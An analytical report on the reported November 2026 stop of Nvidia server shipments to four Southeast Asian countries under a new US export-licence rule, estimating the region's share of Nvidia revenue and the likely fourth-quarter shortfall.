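# Financial and market consequences for Nvidia of the November 2026 Southeast Asia shipment stop

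## What was stopped, by whom and when

On 26 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers, which build its chips into finished machines, to stop shipping those machines to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. In this report, "the shipment stop" means that reported instruction. A week earlier, the US Commerce Department had brought into force a rule (the November rule) requiring exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to those four countries and Brazil. Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors most AI developers use to train and run large models. The US government has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022, and it believes Chinese firms were still getting them through the countries covered by the November rule.

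The financial effect of the stop depends partly on how much of it is Nvidia's own choice. Nvidia could resume the sales it is withholding out of caution as soon as its lawyers are satisfied, but it needs a licence to resume those the law blocks.

### How a chip gets to Malaysia

Most Nvidia chips pass through several companies before anyone uses them. Nvidia designs the chip and pays a contract manufacturer, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make it. Nvidia then sells the chip to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, both American, which mounts several chips in a machine with memory, networking and cooling. The server maker sells the machine to a cloud company, which might install it in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, and rent it by the hour or year to customers who can use it remotely over the internet.

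Washington was worried about who was renting Nvidia servers in the four countries. Cloud companies there can buy the servers and rent them to Chinese customers who face restrictions on buying the same chips, according to *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com. US export law did not bar this before November. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that legal position to a 2009 advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The bureau concluded that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, and it repeated the view in 2014.

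A separate worry is that chips bought by a company in Singapore can be smuggled into China, which no advisory opinion ever allowed. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters summary of the Financial Times story, gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner under scrutiny for possible illegal diversion of chips to China.

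The order of the sales also matters for Nvidia's accounts, because Nvidia's revenue comes from the first sale, to the server maker. If Dell has a finished server in a warehouse and cannot ship it to Johor, Nvidia may already have recorded the revenue for the chips inside. In that case, the stop costs Dell money first and Nvidia only later, if Dell cuts its next order. If Nvidia has not yet delivered the chips to Dell, the delay reduces Nvidia's own sales immediately.

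### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on 16 November. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. But the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed a rule issued "today" in its 16 November statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), and lawyers who have written about the rule also give the 16th. ("Super Intelligence" is the current administration's term for artificial intelligence.) The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November, and the public can comment afterwards.

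The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains two licence requirements that bear on the shipment stop, and they roughly match the two concerns.

To prevent smuggling, the bureau requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer's tenants are, because it considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. It exempts chips bound for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as the government receives certain reports. An Amazon data centre in Singapore, unlike a Singaporean-owned one, can therefore still lawfully receive servers without a licence.

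The requirement aimed at renting depends on how the chips will be used and applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre supplying a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (here, the relevant country is China). The bureau will review these applications case by case. The requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

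Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a processor's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units. About 760 H100s would therefore reach the threshold, as would a smaller number of newer, faster chips. The clusters used to train leading models are much larger. A cloud company cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across several buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that operate as a single networked system.

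The rule covers export-control classes 3A090 and 4A090 and some related items, according to Morrison Foerster. In practice, these include Nvidia's advanced data-centre processors and the servers that contain them. The rule applies to exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country, so a server built in Taiwan needs a licence to go to Malaysia, just as one built in Texas does. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and the bureau has threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

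### Ninety days to do what?

Under the rule, a data centre that was already supplying significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies before publication, and that wants to carry on, "must obtain a license" within 90 days of the effective date or face future export restrictions. EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* correctly gives existing providers until February to obtain a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) wrongly gives cloud providers 90 days to apply for one.

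Counted from 19 November, the 90 days end on 17 February 2027. A provider that applies on 16 February would be in time if it only has to file within the 90 days, but almost certainly too late if the bureau must also reach its decision by then. In that case, the provider would have to file some unknown number of weeks earlier.

The 90 days protect existing services to Chinese tenants and do not pause the rule as a whole. The licence requirement for new servers going to the four countries has applied since 19 November. The only relief for goods that Morrison Foerster mention is a conditional 30-day clause for qualifying shipments already on their way.

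### What the law forbids and what Nvidia held back

From 19 November, Dell needed a licence to send a new Nvidia server to a Malaysian-owned cloud company, unless the server was already in transit and qualified under the clause for such shipments. This requirement applied whether or not Nvidia told Dell to stop shipping. If the shipment stop consisted only of such orders, the November rule would fully explain it.

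The stop looks wider than the licence rule in one respect and narrower in another. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits Times' summary of a Financial Times report. The summary includes no exception for American-owned buyers, whom the rule exempts. Brazil faces the same licence requirement but is not on the reported list. Nobody has publicly explained the omission, though there may have been few orders bound for Brazil.

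The halt most likely happened because Nvidia and the server makers have not finished working out which orders need a licence. The Financial Times left open whether it would last only while the companies deal with the new compliance requirements. That work is considerable because the bureau expects exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership or control. A buyer with no Chinese tenants today may also take some on next year, which would trigger the second licence requirement after the sale. Nvidia cannot leave all this to Dell, because US export law forbids a company to sell or supply goods when it knows that a violation is about to occur, even if another company ships them.

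Morrison Foerster also points out that the bureau used the rule to make "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Those assertions are hard to reconcile with the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014. A supplier that had treated those opinions as settled might well prefer to hold all shipments for a few weeks rather than guess which deals the government now regards as suspect.

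The cost to Nvidia depends on who owns the buyer. Orders from locally owned cloud companies are waiting for the US government to act, while those from American-owned companies, if the stop covers them at all, are waiting only for Nvidia and some paperwork. Neither the total value of the held orders nor the split between the two groups is public.

### How good the evidence is

The account of the reported instruction comes from one Financial Times story, which cites three unnamed people it described as familiar with the matter. Reuters repeated the story with attribution and did not claim to have confirmed it. The versions on smaller sites trace back to the same report, so they are not independent confirmation. Nikkei Asia had reported on 23 November, the day Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, that suppliers were suspending shipments to the region. That earlier report,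 from a separate newsroom, gives the Financial Times story some support.

Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro have neither confirmed nor denied the shipment stop in the coverage. Reuters asked all three for comment outside business hours and got no immediate response. Later the same day, *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Nvidia had declined to comment and that Dell and Supermicro had not replied.

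The Financial Times relied on three anonymous sources, but its claim is not very surprising. Even without an instruction from Nvidia, the law required server makers to halt unlicensed deliveries to locally owned buyers. The evidence for Nvidia's part in the decision and for the breadth of the stop does depend on those sources. The start date is also uncertain. The newspaper published on 26 November, but Nvidia must have given the instruction earlier, and Nikkei Asia's story suggests that deliveries were already dwindling by the 23rd.

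By early December, neither reports of resumed shipments nor published Commerce guidance on the new licences had surfaced. One executive had complained to the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The lack of reported shipments is weak evidence that the stop was still complete, because server makers do not usually announce individual deliveries and the government keeps licence applications confidential. Some buyers could have been receiving machines again without public knowledge.

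### Where the dates fall in Nvidia's year

Nvidia reports its results every quarter, but its quarters do not follow the calendar. Its financial year ends on the last Sunday of January and is named after the year in which it ends. The fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 runs from 26 October 2026 to 31 January 2027. It has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13 because a year is slightly longer than 52 weeks, so Nvidia occasionally has to add a week.

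With each set of results, Nvidia publishes guidance, its forecast for the quarter already under way. The revenue forecast is usually a single figure, plus or minus 2%. Investors judge the next results largely against that figure, so a delayed sale that pushes revenue below the forecast can hurt the share price even if the customer still wants the goods.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce releases the November rule |
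| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia publishes its third-quarter results |
| 19 November 2026 | The November rule takes effect |
| 23 November 2026 | Nikkei Asia reports that suppliers are suspending shipments |
| 26 November 2026 | The Financial Times reports the shipment stop |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the rule close |
| 31 January 2027 | Nvidia's fourth quarter ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing providers to Chinese companies must hold a licence |

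Nvidia published its results one day after the rule and nine days before the Financial Times story. Its managers could have read the rule before publishing, but investors did not yet know of a halt in shipments. The rule took effect with 74 of the quarter's 98 days remaining, so a stop lasting until the end of January would cover about 75% of the quarter.

The February deadline falls 17 days after the quarter closes. If a cloud company with Chinese tenants waits for its licence before buying servers, its order could therefore move from the fourth quarter into the next financial year without being cancelled.

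## How much Nvidia sells to Southeast Asia

Published figures for Southeast Asia's share of Nvidia's revenue range from less than 1% to almost half because they assign sales to countries in different ways. For example, Nvidia might send an invoice to the Singapore office of a customer that has its headquarters in California and runs its servers in Ohio. The billing location of that sale is Singapore, but the headquarters location and the destination, where the server runs, are both the United States.

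The evidence suggests that sales shipped to the four countries make up about 4% of Nvidia's revenue, though 1% and 8% are both possible. The share has to be estimated because Nvidia's recent filings don't break down revenue by destination, which is what determines whether the shipment stop affects a sale.

### The $104 billion booked in Singapore

On the day the Financial Times reported the stop, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026) called the region lucrative and put Nvidia's 2025 revenue through its Singapore subsidiary at $104 billion, up 72%. Readers could easily take this to mean that the stop put $104 billion a year at risk.

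The number comes from the subsidiary's annual accounts, which the Financial Times had written about nine days earlier. Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026), which reproduces part of that article, gives the subsidiary's revenue as $117.8 billion in the 12 months to January 2026, including $13.6 billion from another Nvidia company. That leaves $104.2 billion from outside customers. "2025" therefore means a financial year, which Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026) dates from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026. Nvidia's total revenue for that year was $215.9 billion, so about 48% of it went through the Singapore company.

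But a subsidiary in Singapore makes these sales to customers all over the world. According to the Financial Times, only a small quantity of Nvidia's chips ends up in Singapore or passes through it. The subsidiary's profit is consistent with this. It was $53 million, less than 0.05% of revenue, in a year when Nvidia's overall pre-tax profit was more than 65% of revenue. The subsidiary evidently passes nearly all the money on to other parts of the group.

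A second check comes from *Segment Information*, the note in Nvidia's annual report that breaks down revenue by where customers are headquartered. It puts sales to customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China at $4.3 billion for the year. Even if all of those sales went through Singapore, about $100 billion of the $104 billion must have come from companies headquartered in the United States, Taiwan or China.

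The subsidiary's outside revenue grew 72% mainly because Nvidia as a whole grew. That rate implies outside revenue of about $60.6 billion the year before, which was 46% of Nvidia's total that year.

The Singapore figure that Nvidia used to publish counted revenue by customers' billing location, so it is not comparable to the $104 billion, though news coverage often treats the $104 billion as its latest value. The published figure for fiscal 2025 was $23.7 billion, about $37 billion less than the subsidiary's outside revenue that year. The difference is presumably sales that the Singapore company made to customers with billing addresses elsewhere.

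### Invoices sent to Singapore

Until mid-2025, Nvidia broke down its revenue by billing location and listed Singapore separately. In its filing for the quarter to 27 July 2025, it reported $10.2 billion billed to Singapore, 22% of revenue and 81% more than a year earlier. Nvidia explained in a footnote that customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing and that the products almost always went elsewhere.

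According to the same footnote, over 99% of the "controlled" data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore came from orders by customers based in the United States. "Controlled" here means products in export classes 3A090.a and 4A090.a, the kind of goods now held up.

That 99% figure makes large direct purchases by Singaporean companies very unlikely, but purchases through American server makers, which are among Nvidia's direct customers, could still have been large. The footnote is unclear about whether "customers" means the companies placing the orders or the companies that end up using the machines. If Supermicro ordered chips, had Nvidia send the invoice to an office in Singapore, and sold the finished servers to a Malaysian cloud company, Nvidia could count that as an order from a US-based customer.

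Nvidia earns much less from goods physically delivered to Singapore than from sales billed there. The Financial Times article reported that Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue in Singapore in fiscal 2025, but that less than 2% of its revenue came from chips that landed in the country. Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, put physical deliveries at less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA’s Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025).

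People have been misreading the billing figure for years. In late 2023, after Nvidia billed $2.7 billion to Singapore in one quarter, Data Center Dynamics reported that Nvidia was "shipping a surprising amount of its products to Singapore". It calculated that Singapore had spent $600 per resident on Nvidia chips that quarter, ten times as much as the United States. Such an odd result should have cast doubt on the assumption that the products billed to Singapore were shipped there.

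The confusion resurfaced on 3 December 2026, when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Told that 22% of revenue was significant, he replied that "it has never been 22 percent", according to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026). He is right about where the chips went, but the 22% figure does appear in Nvidia's July 2025 filing, as a share of billing.

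### The switch to headquarters

In its next quarterly filing, for the three months to 26 October 2025, Nvidia replaced the table of revenue by billing location with one based on where customers have their headquarters. It explained that billing location often reflected where a customer centralised its invoices, and that headquarters location gave "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". The new table has no separate line for Singapore. Nvidia also recalculated earlier periods on the new basis, so figures for the July 2025 quarter are available on both.

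| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | By billing location | By headquarters location |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $23.5 billion | $32.9 billion |
| Singapore | $10.2 billion | No separate line |
| Taiwan | $8.5 billion | $8.9 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $2.8 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Other | $1.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Total | $46.7 billion | $46.7 billion |

The new method adds $9.4 billion to the revenue attributed to the United States, nearly as much as it removes from Singapore. All countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China, a group that now includes Singapore, account for $1.0 billion, or about 2% of revenue.

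The change of method can also be mistaken for a change in the business. EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026) notes that customers outside the United States accounted for 50% of revenue in the July 2025 filing and 31% in the October one. The drop came from the new method, since the July share was already 30% when measured by customers' headquarters.

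Nvidia's revenue from China for the quarter is $1.2 billion higher when counted by customer headquarters than by billing address, so at least that much came from Chinese-headquartered companies with billing addresses outside China. The tables do not identify those addresses, but some may well be in Singapore.

The timing of Nvidia's change to how it reported Singapore revenue attracted suspicion. *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that in June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation over possible chip smuggling, on an internal block list. The last Singapore figure covers the quarter that ended in July 2025. Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that it is impossible to tell from public information whether the block listing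 led to the reporting change.

The new table classifies revenue by customers' headquarters, which Nvidia warns in its filings may differ from the shipping location. The table therefore does not show where Nvidia ships its chips, although Huang told the senators that Nvidia had changed it so that shareholders could understand this. John Reed Stark, a former lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), made the same objection to EconoTimes, but he also said that the rules allow a company to classify revenue by headquarters.

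The switch removed less information about sales to Southeast Asia than one might expect from the argument over it, because the old Singapore line mostly recorded American companies' paperwork and included nothing identifiable about Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia.

Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked Nvidia for "a complete accounting" of its revenue from Singapore, Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries, and of the chips it had sold or shipped there. Huang agreed to provide it. If the committee publishes it, the accounting of chips shipped would be far more useful than either table. Senators Wyden and Warren have separately asked for a written explanation, by 14 December, of the reporting change.

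### The latest table

Nvidia's (2026) latest geographic table covers the quarter ended 26 July 2026. The report for the quarter ended 25 October should have included a newer one, but Nvidia missed the 4 December filing deadline. ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the delay to weaknesses in Nvidia's internal controls over financial reporting. The filing should arrive by 9 December, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026).

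| Headquarters location | Revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $60.1 billion | 62.4% |
| Taiwan | $27.0 billion | 28.0% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $7.9 billion | 8.2% |
| Other | $1.3 billion | 1.3% |
| Total | $96.2 billion | 100% |

Nvidia does not report revenue separately for any of the four countries. A Malaysian company that buys directly from Nvidia is counted under "Other", along with all direct customers in Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf. Direct sales to companies headquartered in the four countries were therefore at most 1.3% of revenue, and probably well below that.

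This limit applies only to direct sales. If a Johor cloud company buys its servers from Dell, the chips in them count as American sales in this table, and if it buys from a Taiwanese manufacturer, they count as Taiwanese sales. Chips for an Amazon data centre in Singapore also count as American sales unless a Taiwanese manufacturer buys them first.

Purchasing arrangements can change the table's figures substantially in a single quarter. Between the April and July 2026 quarters, the figure for Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while the figure for the United States fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. Taiwanese manufacturers probably bought chips for machines that American companies had ordered, since Taiwan's own demand for AI chips is unlikely to have more than doubled in three months.

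The revenue line for Chinese-headquartered customers is harder to interpret. Nvidia's shipments to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter, or under $0.9 billion. The remaining sales on this line, at least $7 billion, could include gaming and networking products and chips for servers that Chinese manufacturers sell abroad. If any of those servers go to Southeast Asia, this line also includes some of the region's business, but Nvidia does not break it down.

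Nvidia says its control weaknesses caused no misstatement in its published accounts. But it is re-examining certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan, including any accounting consequences. This is a reason for some caution about the Taiwanese figures, on which much of what follows depends.

### Tracing the chips through Taiwan

Nvidia has occasionally estimated where its end customers, the companies that ordered the machines, are based. It estimated that end customers based in the United States and Europe accounted for 86% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese-headquartered customers in the October 2025 quarter, and 76% in fiscal 2026 as a whole.

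The other 24% gives a rough idea of how much Nvidia sells to the rest of the world. Taiwanese-headquartered customers spent $42.3 billion in fiscal 2026, and 24% of that is $10.2 billion. Adding the $4.3 billion in the "Other" line makes $14.5 billion, or 6.7% of Nvidia's revenue.

That pool includes buyers in Southeast Asia, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, the Gulf and Taiwan, and the "Other" line also includes European companies that buy directly. The four countries would reach 6.7% by this calculation only if they accounted for nearly all of the demand outside the United States, Europe and China.

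The calculation has some weaknesses:

- Nvidia's percentage applies only to data-centre revenue, whereas the $42.3 billion includes everything that Taiwanese companies bought. This probably makes the pool a little too large.
- The percentage moves around. If it was 86% in the October quarter and 76% for the year, it must have averaged about 71% in the other three quarters.
- Nvidia counts where end customers are based. A server for an American company's data centre in Malaysia is outside the pool, even though its destination is Malaysia.
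- Servers that Dell and Supermicro sell to local companies are also outside the pool, because Nvidia's sale was to an American customer.

The July 2026 table came without an updated estimate. If the share were still 24%, it would amount to $6.5 billion of the much larger Taiwanese line for the quarter, and the pool including "Other" would be 8.1% of revenue. But if the extra Taiwanese purchases were mostly for American companies, as seems likely, the true share is now below 24% and the 8.1% figure is too high.

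### What is known about each country

Singapore is the best documented of the four destinations, but probably not the largest. Physical deliveries there made up at most 1% or 2% of Nvidia's revenue, depending on the source, though both figures predate the growth of the past two years. Huang told the Senate that Singapore "is not a region where we ship much product for destination".

Nvidia gives no figure for Malaysia in its filings by any of the three counts. The country matters because Singaporean companies can put their servers there. Megaspeed has a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatric, and a sale to such a group might have a Singaporean customer, a Malaysian destination and a Chinese user. A low figure for deliveries to Singapore is therefore not evidence that the figure for the region is low.

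Nvidia does not report Thailand or Indonesia separately either. Splitting a regional estimate between these two and Malaysia would be guesswork.

### American clouds, local clouds and Chinese tenants

The owner of a data centre matters as much as its location, because American-owned sites remain exempt from the November rule's country licence. Nvidia's filings do not separate American buyers from others in the region, but they do give a rough split for its worldwide sales. In the July 2026 quarter, 51% of revenue came from hyperscale customers, Nvidia's term for the largest cloud and internet companies. Another 42% came from "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise", which would normally include a locally owned company renting out servers in Johor.

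If an American cloud company buys servers for its own data centre in Malaysia, the sale is exempt but still counts towards Southeast Asia's share by destination. If it rents capacity from a Malaysian company instead, the Malaysian company is the buyer and the exemption does not apply. Nvidia lists hyperscalers' use of AI clouds among the reasons for growth in that category, so some of the demand behind locally owned data centres is American.

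The best evidence on Chinese-linked demand is a report in The Information, which Rogelberg cites, that Megaspeed and Speedmatric moved at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang had said there was no evidence of such smuggling, but he acknowledged at the Senate hearing that Nvidia's chips had been smuggled to China.

If those chips were all sold in Nvidia's fiscal years 2025 and 2026, they would account for about 2% of its revenue for the two years. That would be a large share for one buyer, and it makes a regional total of 1% look low for that period.

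The Business Times' *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit* (2026) gives a larger amount, $13 billion. The figure comes from company records, reviewed by Reuters, of deals with a unit of Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, and with a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. It may overlap with the $7.5 billion, and it does not measure Nvidia's revenue, because contracts can cover several years and include other companies' equipment. It could also count the same machines twice if it combines purchases from the supplier with business done for Alibaba.

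Neither figure describes current sales. Nvidia reportedly stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and there is no public data on how much of Megaspeed's demand moved to other companies in the region.

### What customs records can and cannot show

Trade statistics are the obvious way to check an estimate drawn from Nvidia's accounts, because customs officers record the movement of goods rather than invoices. The most relevant series would be Taiwan's exports of servers to each of the four countries and Malaysia's imports of servers and computer parts. Both would need substantial adjustment to be comparable with Nvidia's revenue.

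Customs categories are based on the type of machine, so they include servers with chips from AMD and other Nvidia competitors, and servers with no AI chips. The declared value also covers the complete machine. When a Taiwanese manufacturer ships a server to Johor, the price includes memory, storage, cooling and the manufacturer's margin, but Nvidia earns revenue only from the parts it supplied.

Re-exports can also be counted twice. A server that travels from Taiwan to Singapore and then to Malaysia can appear in both countries' imports, which inflates their combined total. Factories in the region also import components and export finished equipment, so the import figures include goods that do not reflect local demand, such as boards that pass through a Malaysian assembly line on their way to Texas.

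A server that enters Malaysia legally and is then smuggled to China inflates Malaysia's apparent use of AI chips. It should still count as a Malaysian sale when estimating what the shipment stop costs Nvidia, because the stop prevents the delivery to Malaysia.

All these adjustments except the last would lower the raw customs total. The total could also be too low, for instance if importers declare expensive processor boards as general computer parts and an analyst counts only complete servers.

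### A low, a middle and a high share

The shares below cover Nvidia products destined for the four countries, regardless of who owns the data centre. They come from Nvidia's filings and the Singapore government's statement, and have not been checked against customs records.

| Estimate | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | Singapore's ceiling for physical deliveries, applied to all four countries |
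| Middle | 4% | Half of the fiscal 2026 pool of 6.7%, plus an allowance for sales through American companies |
| High | 8% | The entire pool, at the size implied by the July 2026 quarter |

The low figure is correct only if deliveries to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia together make up no more than that 1%. Nothing in Nvidia's accounts contradicts this, but the amounts reported for Megaspeed make it hard to believe.

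The middle figure starts from half of the pool, or about 3.4%. Giving half to four countries is a judgement, and perhaps too high, because the pool also includes Japan, India and the Gulf. But the pool leaves out American companies' own data centres in the region and everything that local companies buy from Dell and Supermicro. Rounding up to 4% allows a little for those sales, though it could easily be too little, because the reported stop involves both Dell and Supermicro.

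The high figure treats every customer in the pool as Southeast Asian, which is certainly wrong. The true share could in principle still be higher if Nvidia sells enough to the region through American companies. One reason to doubt a share as high as 8% of total revenue is that, if all the region's buyers belonged to Nvidia's AI cloud and enterprise category, they would account for 19% of that category's worldwide revenue. At a 4% share, they would account for just under 10%.

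## How to estimate the revenue delayed or lost

If the four countries account for 4% of Nvidia's revenue, a shipment stop lasting until the end of January would hold up about $3.6 billion of fourth-quarter sales. If Nvidia sold half of those chips to other buyers before the quarter ended, the shortfall would be about $1.8 billion. Nvidia has published neither number. The first comes from multiplying Nvidia's revenue forecast by the estimated share and the fraction of the quarter the stop would cover, and the second adds a guess about how many chips other buyers would take.

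### The quarter the stop interrupts

On 17 November Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, 20% more than in the previous quarter and 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion. Hyperscale customers spent $60.1 billion and other data-centre customers $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the results filing. Spending by the other data-centre customers, which should include most locally owned cloud companies in Southeast Asia, had almost tripled in a year.

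Nvidia forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, according to the company release that TechPowerUp reposted as *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). That is a range of $126.1 billion to $133.9 billion. Analysts had expected $125.1 billion, according to Wheatley's *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief, raised the growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%. That year begins on 1 February 2027, the day after the fourth quarter ends.

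The fourth quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, which makes growth look stronger than it is. Nvidia averaged $8.9 billion a week in the third quarter, and $130 billion over 14 weeks is $9.3 billion a week. Weekly sales would therefore rise by only about 4%, although the quarterly total would rise by 12%. Any estimate that starts from $130 billion should divide the length of the stop by 98 days, because using the usual 91 would overstate the loss.

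### Does the guidance already allow for the rule?

The Commerce Department released the November rule a day before Nvidia published this guidance, and analysts knew about it. Hours before the results, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia earnings in focus* (2026) reported that analysts would be watching the sales forecast and Nvidia's chip sales in Asia, particularly Singapore. A stop that reduces revenue by $3 billion would leave Nvidia on target if Kress had already taken that amount off the forecast for the rule, but would push revenue most of the way to the bottom of the range if she had taken off nothing.

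Nvidia's published outlook does not mention the rule. Its only geographic assumption is that there will be no "Data Center compute revenue from China", meaning no sales of AI processors to that country. This is separate from the shipment stop, since a server sold to a Malaysian company is not a sale to China even if all the tenants are Chinese. The two could overlap slightly, because the outlook does not define "China". Nvidia's recent tables assign revenue to the country where the customer is headquartered. If the outlook does the same, it also excludes processors that Chinese companies buy for their own sites in Malaysia.

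*英伟达财报电话会* (2026), 东方财富网's Chinese account of the earnings call, also gives no estimate of the rule's effect, although it summarises management's answers on policy risk as well as the opening remarks. Management told investors it would keep talking to the US government. Harvey Jones, the chairman, pointed to a new board committee on national security and export controls, which the company had announced that morning. Kress said the fiscal 2028 forecast took account of how ready data centres were, how strong and lasting demand was, and whether customers could raise the money, but she did not list export licences among these factors. The account relies on an abridged, AI-assisted translation, so it may omit a passing remark about the rule.

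Two features of the guidance could be signs of caution. The range is 3% either way instead of the usual 2%, and the implied growth in weekly sales is modest for a company that had just grown 20% in a quarter. But either of two other events would be enough to justify a wider range. Nvidia had lost its chief executive five days earlier, and it was switching customers to a new generation of hardware, Vera Rubin.

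The $130 billion figure probably includes no specific deduction for a shipment stop. Kress may have considered the rule and judged that other customers would take the chips, which would leave nothing to deduct. Nvidia might next address this in its overdue quarterly filing, expected by 9 December.

### When Nvidia records a sale

US accounting standards require a company to record revenue when control of the goods passes to its customer. Signs that control has passed include the customer having legal title, physical possession, the risk of loss and an obligation to pay. Nvidia's customer is usually the server maker, so Nvidia records the sale once Dell or a Taiwanese manufacturer has control of the chips. The exact day depends on delivery terms that the companies do not publish.

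Nvidia has most likely already recorded the revenue for chips in servers that were finished by 26 November. It would have to reverse some of that revenue only if Dell had a right to return the chips or Nvidia agreed to take them back as a favour to a large customer.

The reported instruction doesn't prevent Dell from accepting more chips in Texas. But Dell has little reason to accept chips for a Johor order that it can't ship, unless it expects a licence soon or has another buyer.

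Nvidia can't easily record the sale while storing the chips on Dell's behalf, because accounting standards allow that only under strict conditions. For example, the customer must have a real reason for the arrangement, and the supplier must set the goods aside and be unable to send them to anyone else.

The shortfall depends considerably on how quickly the server makers react. If they keep taking chips for four weeks after 26 November before cutting their orders, Nvidia would lose 39 days of sales to the region during the quarter instead of 67. At a 4% share, the shortfall before resale would be $2.1 billion instead of $3.6 billion, and the server makers would be holding the other $1.5 billion worth of chips.

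### The formula

A simple estimate ignores that lag and treats each server that fails to reach the region as a sale Nvidia fails to make at the same moment:

> Revenue delayed or lost = quarterly revenue × the region's share × the fraction of the quarter stopped × (1 − the fraction resold elsewhere)

Nvidia's revenue guidance for the quarter is $130 billion. The 67 days from 26 November to 31 January are 68% of the quarter. If the region accounts for 4% of revenue, Nvidia would normally sell $5.2 billion there in the quarter, including about $3.6 billion in those 67 days. If other buyers take half of that, $1.8 billion is delayed or lost.

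The table includes the low, middle and high shares estimated above, along with some rounder figures.

| Region's share of revenue | Shortfall with no resale | Shortfall with half resold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (low estimate) | $0.9 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 2% | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 4% (middle estimate) | $3.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 5% | $4.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 8% (high estimate) | $7.1 billion | $3.6 billion |
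| 10% | $8.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Nvidia's revenue guidance of $130 billion allows for a shortfall of 3%, or $3.9 billion. If none of the chips were resold, a regional share of about 4.4% would produce a shortfall that large. If half were resold, the share would have to be about 8.8%, which is above even the high estimate.

These thresholds assume that Nvidia would otherwise have had revenue of exactly $130 billion, but it may well have been heading for more. According to Wheatley's figures, its third-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion above the $109.1 billion analysts expected. A surprise of that size in the fourth quarter would fully offset a loss as large as the middle estimate. Nvidia could therefore beat its guidance in February despite losing several billion dollars to the stop, and outsiders couldn't detect the loss from total revenue.

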